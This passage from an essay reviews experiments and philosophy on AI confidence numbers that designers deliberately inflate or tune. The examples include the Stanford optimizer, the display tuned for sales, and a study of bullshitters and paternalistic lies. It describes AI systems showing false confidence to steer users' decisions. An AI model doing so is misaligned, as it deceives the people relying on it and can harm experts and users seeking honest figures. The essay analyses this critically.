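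Making an AI's confidence numbers worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones can harm the person relying on them more than a moderate loss of accuracy would. Li and Steyvers derive a formula for the accuracy of someone who knows what the numbers mean and uses them in the best way. Suppose she is right 60% of the time on her own. According to their formula, an AI that is right 70% of the time but has a ranking score of only 0.58 brings her to about 70%. An AI that is right 65% of the time, with a ranking score of 0.86, brings her to about 75%, because she can tell when to ignore it. In an experiment, 110 people watched animations of colored dots and judged which color was most common. They made better decisions when the AI's confidence numbers better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Li and Steyvers also found cases in which the less accurate AI helped more.

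### Learning from feedback

Few users keep written records, so it matters how well people correct distorted numbers from memory. *Learning to Trust*, published in March 2026, tested this with 200 people. In each of 50 rounds, a participant watched moving dots for one second, saw the AI's guess at the most common color and its confidence in that guess, and judged whether the guess was right. The colors were equally common, so the confidence number was the only useful clue. The AI's guess was counted as right half the time, and participants learned after each round whether they had judged it correctly.

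| Confidence numbers | Correct judgments, first 10 rounds | Last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People who saw inflated numbers started out worse than those who saw standard ones but caught up completely. They accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end. The reversed numbers contained just as much information, yet 44% of the people who saw them were still at most 60% accurate over the last 20 rounds. In each of the other groups, fewer than 15% did that badly.

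The researchers explain the learning with a model of how a person turns a displayed confidence c into her own estimate v that the AI is right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is her baseline trust in the AI, and w is her sensitivity to the number. With b = 0 and w = 1, she takes the number at face value. After each round she compares her estimate with the result g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both quantities in proportion to her error:

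new b = b + k₁ × (g − v)

new w = w + k₂ × (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c))

The learning rates k₁ and k₂ differ from person to person and also depend on whether the AI was right. The average participant started with baseline trust b at about 0.60 and sensitivity w at about 0.69, so she treats a displayed 90% as about 89%. If the AI is then wrong, and she learns at the rates estimated for the group that saw inflated numbers (k₁ = 0.46 and k₂ = 0.05 after an AI error), b drops to 0.19 and w to 0.59. The next time she sees 90%, she treats it as about 82%. By the fiftieth round, this group's average baseline trust had fallen from 0.62 to −1.9, while its sensitivity to the number had risen.

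To learn the reversed code, a person's w has to fall below zero, even though she strongly expects higher numbers to mean more reliable answers. Those who succeeded ended with an average w of −2.15, while those who failed ended with a w of almost exactly zero, so they had learned to ignore the number but not to reverse it. Display B would be harder still for anyone who learns this way, because no choice of b and w fits its order. She might memorize the display if it has only four numbers, but a real display uses many more.

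### Why a tuned number could lose its effect

The same model suggests that users who get feedback could undo the Stanford group's tuning. The Stanford formula multiplies the log-odds of an answer by α and adds β. If a user's sensitivity settles at 1/α and her baseline trust at −β/α, her estimate equals the AI's original, calibrated probability. She would then also have whatever reluctance led the designer to exaggerate that probability.

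Suppose a user is right 60% of the time on her own and accepts suggestions marked 80% or more. Display A raised her accuracy from 67.5% to 72.5% by leading her to accept the two middle kinds of answer. If she learns that "80%" means 70% and still accepts only answers she believes have at least an 80% chance of being right, she goes back to accepting only the last kind, and her accuracy returns to 67.5%. Feedback might instead teach her to accept any answer more reliable than her own. She would then reach 72.5% with the calibrated display too, so display A loses its advantage in both cases.

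A designer who notices the decline could tune the display again for users who have learned to discount it. Their corrections would then be wrong, and they would have to start learning again. If she kept one permanent rule, even a dishonest one, they would at least have something stable to learn.

Whether any of this happens outside the laboratory depends on feedback, which the participants in *Learning to Trust* got immediately. Someone who checks a rain forecast learns the same day whether it was right, but a doctor may wait months to learn whether a tumor was malignant, and a bank officer never learns whether an applicant he turned down would have repaid. The participants also had no opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's and took part in only one short session. Nobody seems to have tested a display tuned by the Stanford method on people who received feedback over a long period.

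Feedback can also make users too suspicious. In an earlier experiment, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, had people bet up to ten cents on whether an AI had answered a question correctly. Each person saw 60 answers with confidence numbers and learned the result after every bet. For one group, the AI gave five wrong answers with high confidence after the first ten questions, and then its confidence numbers became reliable again. From then on, its members bet five cents on average, compared with seven in a group that had seen only reliable numbers. They were also less accurate in judging whether the AI was right (78% against 89%) and earned 4.0 cents a question instead of 5.2.

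Some of that loss may have come from seeing five wrong answers in a row, regardless of the confidence shown. But a third group saw five right answers with low confidence, and its earnings afterwards were also lower, at 4.2 cents a question, although its bets fell less. So a run of miscalibrated numbers can harm people even after the numbers improve. Dhuliawala and colleagues say their results don't contradict the Stanford group's, because that group did not study how the effects of miscalibration develop over time.

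### Users who don't notice

Without feedback, most people mistake a distorted confidence number for an accurate one. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, reported two experiments, each with 126 people, who had to identify which of three American cities a photograph showed. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants did ten practice tasks, answered questions about the AI, and then did 30 tasks without learning the results.

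In the first experiment, people got no feedback on the practice tasks either. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognized that it was overconfident, and only 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognized that it was underconfident. Most of the others thought the confidence level was about right. The AI's advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when its confidence matched its own accuracy, by 7.2 points when it was overconfident and by 6.5 when it was underconfident. People followed the overconfident AI more often, including when it was wrong, and failed to follow good advice from the underconfident one.

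The Stanford group found that overstatement helped, and its tasks also included city photographs. A likely reason for the different result is the adviser's accuracy. The Stanford adviser was much more accurate than the people it advised, while in the 2024 study the AI was right 70% of the time and people without help were right 65% of the time. Someone who defers more often to an adviser barely better than she is gains little, and she loses the cases in which she was right and the AI was wrong. The Stanford group also fitted its exaggeration to people's behavior, whereas Li and colleagues moved average confidence up or down by ten points.

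In their second experiment, they told participants before practice whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on the ten practice tasks. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognized the fault, but their decisions hardly improved. Advice raised accuracy by 8.0 points with the overconfident AI and 7.0 with the underconfident one, neither significantly different from before, and by 12.5 points with the calibrated one. People who knew the AI was overconfident adopted its advice much less often (46% against 70%), so they rejected more of its correct answers as well as more of its wrong ones. They also trusted its answers less, although the answers were as accurate as before.

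The explanation that participants read may have made this worse. It illustrated overconfidence with an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time. That gap is 20 points, but the gap in the experiment was ten, so anyone who applied the example literally would have corrected twice as much as necessary. Participants also had only ten practice tasks, compared with 50 rounds in *Learning to Trust*. The result shows that a user gains little from hearing that a number is too high unless she also learns by how much. An inflater could tell her that more readily than an optimizer could.

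### Effects on the user's own confidence

A distorted number can also change how sure people are of themselves. A later experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues, *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved toward the AI's confidence and could stay there after the AI was gone. Telling people whether their decisions were correct reduced this shift. An inflated display may therefore make a user too sure of her own judgment as well as the AI's, and correcting the display later may not undo that.

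The drift can do good if the display is less extreme than the user. This is the most likely explanation for the blood-cell experiment in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, which tested 300 novices and found that only the overcautious display improved their judgment once the AI was gone. At the start, almost half of the novices' answers were 10% or below or 90% or above, far more certain than their skill justified. When the group that later saw the overcautious numbers said 90%, the true figure was about 68%. By the final test it was about 77%, so they were still overconfident, but less so. The calibrated display could not make the novices less extreme in this way, because its numbers were even more extreme than their own.

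Participants learned how cautious to be in general. To test whether they had also learned which cells were hard to classify, the researchers corrected everyone's answers for overall overconfidence and compared how much information remained. That information had barely increased, and no more for people who had seen probabilities than for those who had seen only verdicts. The experiment tested novices on one task in one session, so it doesn't show how long the improvement lasts or whether experts would benefit.

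Before they saw the AI, all participants had also practised on 100 cells and been shown the right answer after each one, but they were still badly overconfident. Earlier research the paper cites also found that such feedback doesn't improve people's calibration. So people may learn from feedback to interpret an AI's numbers but remain bad at judging their own certainty.

These results put two of a user's interests in conflict. An overstated number may get her to accept good advice today but leave her more overconfident when she has to decide alone. If the number is understated, her judgment may improve, but she may reject some good advice while she is learning. These effects don't depend on whether the designer knew the number was wrong.

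### Experiments on liars and bullshitters

All these display experiments varied the number, and the participants knew nothing about why the designer had chosen it, so the same figures would have affected them the same way whether they came from a liar or from somebody who never checked. Psychologists have also kept the statements the same and changed what people hear about the speaker.

John Petrocelli, a psychologist at Wake Forest University, has run several experiments of this kind to test Frankfurt's claim that bullshit does more damage than lies. *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit* (Dolan, 2026) describes his latest study, which he ran with Elijah Rice and Joseph Curran. In the first of its three experiments, 204 students rated how likely 42 statements were to be true. Half of them were. The researchers attributed the statements to an average person, a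 known liar or a known bullshitter, and defined the last two terms. Students believed the average person most and the liar least.

It makes sense in itself to give a bullshitter's statements more credit than a liar's, because someone who speaks without regard for truth will be right more often than someone who is trying to deceive.

The second experiment is better evidence of harm. It used the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to find a statement more believable if they have seen it before. The researchers showed 293 students 66 statements, some of them twice, and later asked them to rate the truth of 88, some of them new. They told one group that the statements' author had been instructed to include some obvious lies, and another that the author had been instructed to write without regard for the truth. Half of the students heard this before reading any statements, and half only before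 the final ratings.

An early warning weakened the effect of repetition in every group. A late warning about lies led students to rate the false statements they had already seen as less true, but after a late warning about bullshit, repeated falsehoods still seemed true. In the third experiment, the researchers told 318 students that exactly half of the statements were false, whether the author was a liar or a bullshitter. The pattern was the same, so the students' assumptions about how often liars and bullshitters are wrong can't easily explain it.

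Petrocelli, Seta and Seta (2023) found a similar difference in an earlier study of advertising, published as *Lies and bullshit*. According to Dolan, participants read an advertisement for an invented gluten-free pizza and then learned that the advertiser was a known liar or a known bullshitter. Two weeks later, those told about a bullshitter liked the pizza more than those told about a liar. The researchers call this a sleeper effect, in which a message gains influence over time as people stop discounting its source. But they reported in a conference abstract, *Bullshit Can be More Persuasive Than Lies* (2022), that attitudes were already more favorable immediately after the warning about bullshit, so time can't explain the whole difference.

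If people react to confidence numbers in the same way, the way a company describes its fault after months of use would matter. Customers might discount what they have already absorbed if they hear "we raised these numbers", but not if they hear "we never checked these numbers". They would also learn less from the second message about how to correct the numbers. Both effects would leave the optimizer's users worse off than the inflater's.

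These findings call for caution, though. Petrocelli points out that his participants responded to a label and never met anyone who spoke with indifference to truth. The statements were trivia, and the effect of repetition is only a small part of the damage Frankfurt had in mind. A confidence number, unlike a trivia statement, comes with advice that may be worth taking. In the 2024 study of city photographs, people who learned that the AI was overconfident rejected too much good advice. A stronger reaction to lies could therefore hurt the inflater's users when her system is accurate and protect them when it is not.

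Researchers would have to combine the two methods to find out which fault harms users more. They could give everyone the same inflated numbers, telling one group that the designer knowingly raised them, another that she never checked them, and a third nothing. They could then compare the three groups' decisions. They would also need to repeat the comparison with a display that merges cases, because even people who know exactly what went wrong can't recover information the display left out.

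## Does it matter that the number is chosen for the user's good?

Frankfurt's typical bullshitter acts in his own interest. The orator wants the crowd's admiration, and the advertiser wants to sell something. But a designer who tunes a confidence display may only want to help its readers get more answers right. Most of us judge a salesman who says something not quite true for a commission more harshly than a doctor who does it to spare a patient distress, even if what they say is equally false.

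### The nudge defense

Vodrahalli and colleagues at Stanford raised the objection themselves, acknowledging in their note on ethics that "in our experiments, the AI can mislead the user". They did not think their method was ready for practical use. They say they wanted to show how important it is to model people's reactions when designing an AI for them.

The paper later comes closer to a justification, suggesting that the altered number can be seen as a nudge. People have poor intuitions about probability, so someone who reads 0.7 may not take in what it means, and a different number may help. According to the paper, using the method in practice would also require an accurate model of how people behave. Since nobody can model an individual perfectly, the model would have to account for error.

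In behavioral economics, a nudge is a change in how choices are presented that steers people without taking any option away. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level is nudging its customers. Telling them that the cake has twice as much sugar as it does would not be a nudge. Showing 80% for answers that are right 60% of the time is more like the false sugar figure, unless readers treat a displayed 80% as if it meant 60%. Then they get an accurate impression, as Nizri and colleagues intended. The Stanford group would have counted a number as a success if it improved people's answers, even if it left them with an exaggerated idea of the AI's reliability.

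### Does a good aim remove the bullshit?

On Cova's summary of Frankfurt, a speaker is bullshitting if he is indifferent to the truth and tries to hide that indifference, regardless of what he hopes to achieve. Suppose a nurse tells every frightened patient "You'll be fine" without looking at the chart, and lets them think she has looked. She is being kind, but she would say the same thing whatever was in the chart. On Frankfurt's account she is still bullshitting, much as someone who tells a white lie is still lying, and her kindness affects only how much we blame her.

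Johnson's definition is more lenient, because it doesn't count an assertion as bullshit if the speaker has an adequate excuse for putting another interest ahead of the truth. His kidnapped journalists had such an excuse, since they had no other way to stay alive. A designer usually has other ways to help. For the user who is right 60% of the time on her own but rejects any suggestion marked below 80%, the designer could show the true 65% and add, "You will probably do better by accepting this answer." If that worked as well as a false 80%, the excuse would fail. The excuse would be stronger if users ignored such advice and the stakes were high. The Stanford experiments compared different numbers with one another, so they don't show whether plain advice would have worked as well.

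Johnson's clause also doesn't excuse a designer who knows the calibrated number and shows a different one, because she is lying and the clause covers only bullshit. She needs a defense of well-meant lying, which philosophers have discussed for much longer.

Stokke's *Paternalistic Lying and Deception* describes a paternalistic lie as one that interferes with a person's autonomy, her control over her own life, in order to benefit her. In one of his examples, a father wants his teenage son to take random drug tests, so he falsely says that the boy's grandmother has promised $50 for every test he passes. The son can still take the tests or refuse them, but he is wrong about what he will get if he takes them. Similarly, a user who sees 80% instead of 65% can still reject the answer, but is wrong about how likely they are to be right if they accept it.

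Whether such a lie can be justified depends on one's moral theory. Absolutists such as Kant hold that no lie is ever justified. The philosopher Thomas Hill thinks a person's right to make her own decisions can be overridden, but only to prevent something like a major disaster. In his example, which Stokke discusses, a woman deceives her roommate to keep her from going back to a bad ex-boyfriend. Hill thinks this would be wrong unless the reunion would be that disastrous. By this standard, a few more correct answers about paintings would not justify a false number, though preventing a fatal misdiagnosis might. A consequentialist defense also has a problem, because it requires that no alternative would have had a better result, and the designer could have shown the honest 65% with a line of advice.

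A well-meaning optimizer, who is indifferent to whether her number is true, has better evidence that it will help than most people who tell white lies. They are usually guessing, while she has measured the number's effect. But her evidence covers only the decision she tested. A doctor who sees "80%" beside a diagnosis might use it to tell the patient her odds, or to decide whether to order a second scan. The optimizer can't supply a true figure for these purposes, as a liar who knew it could, and her data wouldn't show that her number is unfit for them.

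### How people judge well-meant lies

Psychologists have tested how people react to learning that someone lied to benefit them or somebody else. In *Prosocial lies*, Levine and Schweitzer (2015) used a game in which a "sender" learns how a coin landed and reports it to a partner, who then picks heads or tails. In the first experiment, the truth would usually earn the sender $2 and the partner nothing, while a lie would usually earn the sender $1.75 and the partner $1. The 121 participants were the partners. After learning what their sender had done, they could keep a dollar or pass it to the sender, who would receive three dollars and could return half or keep it all. Participants passed the dollar to 56% of the liars and 32% of the honest senders.

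Liars also earned this trust when they gained from the lie themselves. In another experiment, with 293 people, participants trusted 59% of the senders whose lies benefited both sides, compared with 36% of the senders who told the truth when they could have told such a lie.

The last experiment measured trust in someone's goodwill separately from trust in what they say. The 457 participants learned that a sender had either told four helpful lies or told the truth four times at the partner's expense. Some then played the money-passing game, and again trusted the liar more often than the honest sender (57% against 40%). Others received the sender's report on whether a jar held an odd or even amount of money, and could either rely on it or check it. Relying on the report paid $1.50 if it was true and nothing if it was false, while checking always paid $1. The helpful liar's report was relied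 on by 37% of participants, and the honest sender's by 57%.

A confidence display works only if users trust its numbers. Users who find out that a company adjusts the numbers for their benefit may think well of the company but stop believing the numbers.

Those lies also brought the partner more money, which almost everybody wants. Often, though, a liar has to guess what the other person wants. In *Paternalistic lies* (2018), Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg ran seven studies with 2,260 people and found that recipients appreciate lies that clearly benefit them but penalize lies that rest on such guesses.

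In the first study, 192 people played a version of the coin game and then rated the sender's moral character from 1 to 7. When the lie got them two lottery tickets instead of one, they rated liars slightly above honest senders (4.54 against 3.99), a difference just short of statistical significance. In other groups, the lie only swapped their ticket for one that people on average found equally attractive (for example, a 50% chance of $1 for a 25% chance of $2.25). These groups rated liars at 3.62 and honest senders at 4.94.

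Lupoli and his co-authors asked 223 people whether they would rather have $10 immediately or $30 in three months. Those who later got one of these because someone lied were less satisfied with it than those who got it because someone told the truth, even when it was the one they had wanted.

Explaining the good intention helped liars only a little. In a study of 528 people, participants could take up to $10 from a bonus that the sender might win. They took $1.97 on average from liars and $1.23 from honest senders. Half of the participants had received a note from the sender saying, "Just trying to get you the outcome I thought you'd want." The note improved their opinion of liars but didn't reduce the amount they took. In a later study, 206 people read stories about officials, doctors and financial advisers who lied. Some versions stated as fact that the liar meant well, which raised ratings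 of the liar's moral character only from 3.53 to 3.76.

A tuned confidence number can resemble either kind of lie. If the user only wants to name the right city in a photograph, a display that helps her answer correctly more often is like the second lottery ticket. But suppose a hospital tunes its display so that more patients choose the operation with the best survival rate. Some patients would accept a shorter life to avoid the side effects, so the designer has guessed wrong about what they want.

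All the senders in these games knew how the coin had landed, so the experiments show how people judge well-meant lies but are weaker evidence of how they judge well-meant indifference to the truth. If a sender never looked at the coin and reported whatever seemed likely to help, people might judge her less harshly because she contradicted nothing she knew, or more harshly because she didn't bother to look.

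### One method, three purposes

Long before anyone tuned a confidence number, interface designers used deceptions that served both users and businesses. A disconnected "close door" button in an elevator may calm impatient passengers and spare the building's owner some complaints. Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013), in *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, argued that researchers had focused on eliminating malicious deception and ignored deception's positive uses. They defined benevolent deception as "aimed at benefitting the user as well as the developer". Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, pointed out that an AI that models people's minds could manipulate them for some greater good. They wrote that this requires neither malice nor a mistake about anyone's goals, because engineers can deliberately build such behavior with algorithms that optimize it.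 The tailor works this way, predicting how each user will react to each number.

The same method can serve the user or the operator. Vodrahalli and colleagues describe their choice of penalty as arbitrary and suggest that designers could pick another where mistakes are serious. An operator could just as easily replace the penalty for wrong answers with one for lost sales.

The earlier example with four kinds of question shows the difference this makes. Suppose novices are right 60% of the time on their own, experts are right 80% of the time, and both accept any suggestion marked 80% or more. The last row of the table shows a display for an operator who earns a fee for each accepted suggestion.

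| Display | What the designer maximizes | Numbers shown | Novice's accuracy | Expert's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | Accuracy of the numbers | 55%, 65%, 75%, 90% | 67.5% | 82.5% |
| A | Correct final answers | 55%, 80%, 80%, 90% | 72.5% | 77.5% |
| Sales | Accepted suggestions | 80%, 80%, 80%, 90% | 71.25% | 71.25% |

The case for a benevolent purpose is strongest when all the users are novices who want as many right answers as possible. Display A gives them that, and they might well approve if someone explained it to them. But a designer confident of their approval can ask for it openly, for instance with a setting that offers "numbers adjusted to help you decide". Users might also ask why they weren't shown the calibrated numbers and told to accept suggestions above 60%, which would have worked just as well.

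Suppose that one user in ten is an expert. Display A raises average accuracy from 69% to 73%, so a designer who looks only at the average will still choose it. But the experts' accuracy falls by five percentage points. They were using the calibrated numbers correctly, since 80% is the right cutoff for someone who is right 80% of the time. Display A makes them less accurate by correcting a mistake that other people were making, so the designer can't tell them that she misled them for their own good. For the experts, the false number is closer to what Stokke calls a balanced lie, one that benefits some people and harms others.

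The Stanford formula carries this risk because it applies the same adjustment to everybody, and some people can do worse even when the average improves. In simulations by Vodrahalli and colleagues, altering the numbers raised final accuracy by 3.1 percentage points when the advice was right 85% of the time, but by only 0.7 points when it was right 75% of the time. The tailor could avoid the problem by leaving the experts' numbers unchanged.

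In the third case, the operator wants sales. Experts score more than 11 points lower with the sales display because it leads them to accept every suggestion. Yet novices do better with it than with the calibrated numbers, and almost as well as with display A. The operator wasn't trying to help novices, who gain because the AI happens to be more accurate than they are on most questions. An operator who optimized for satisfaction ratings, as in the approval training of chatbots, might choose a similar display if high numbers reassure people.

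None of these designers cares whether "80%" is accurate, and all three would go on showing it if the AI got better at the second kind of question. Display A shows the same numbers in the first two cases, and only the mix of users differs. So if the first case is better than the third, it must be because of what the designer was trying to do, not because she cared more about whether the number was true. Her purpose does affect how much else she needs to know. The designer of display A has to find out which answers are worth accepting, while the operator who depends on fees doesn't need to know whether any of them are right.

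### What a user could check

Because the purpose matters so much, a user would want to know what it is, but she can't easily learn it from her own experience. Suppose a novice keeps a record of the sales display's answers and finds that those marked 80% are right 65% of the time. The number is inflated, but she still does better accepting these answers than relying on herself, so her record gives her no reason to stop. She can't see from it that a third of these answers are right only 55% of the time. She would need roughly 20,000 answers with each display to tell from her overall accuracy whether she was using the sales display or display A.

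An expert could notice the harm more easily, but only by comparing her results with and without the AI. Worse results with it wouldn't prove a selfish motive, since display A also makes experts worse off.

In the Stanford method, the designer writes the number's purpose into the penalty to be minimized, so an auditor with access to the company's code can see whether that penalty counts wrong answers or lost sales. The auditor can also compare results for different groups of users, which would reveal losses that don't show up in an average. Users without that access can at least ask who earns money when they accept a suggestion.

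The difficulty of checking motives may help explain why people value honesty even when they approve of some lies. According to *Moral Judgments of Unconditional Honesty* (2023), people think it matters more to prevent harmful lies than to allow helpful ones. The paper tested this theory in five main experiments. People regard it as ethical to tell the truth without first working out its effects, even though this doesn't always lead to the best result.

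A rule that confidence numbers must be accurate involves the same trade-off. Novices in the example lose the five points they would gain from display A, but the rule prohibits the sales display, and anyone with a list of displayed numbers and outcomes can test whether a company is following it. Accuracy alone doesn't fully protect users, since the loan software truthfully reported 70% for every applicant. The rule would also have to stop companies from merging cases they can tell apart.

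A company that wants to help users could show 65% and put a separate recommendation to accept beside it. The recommendation would give novices the push they need while leaving experts a figure they can use. If the company earned a fee for every acceptance, both groups could discount the recommendation without doubting the number.
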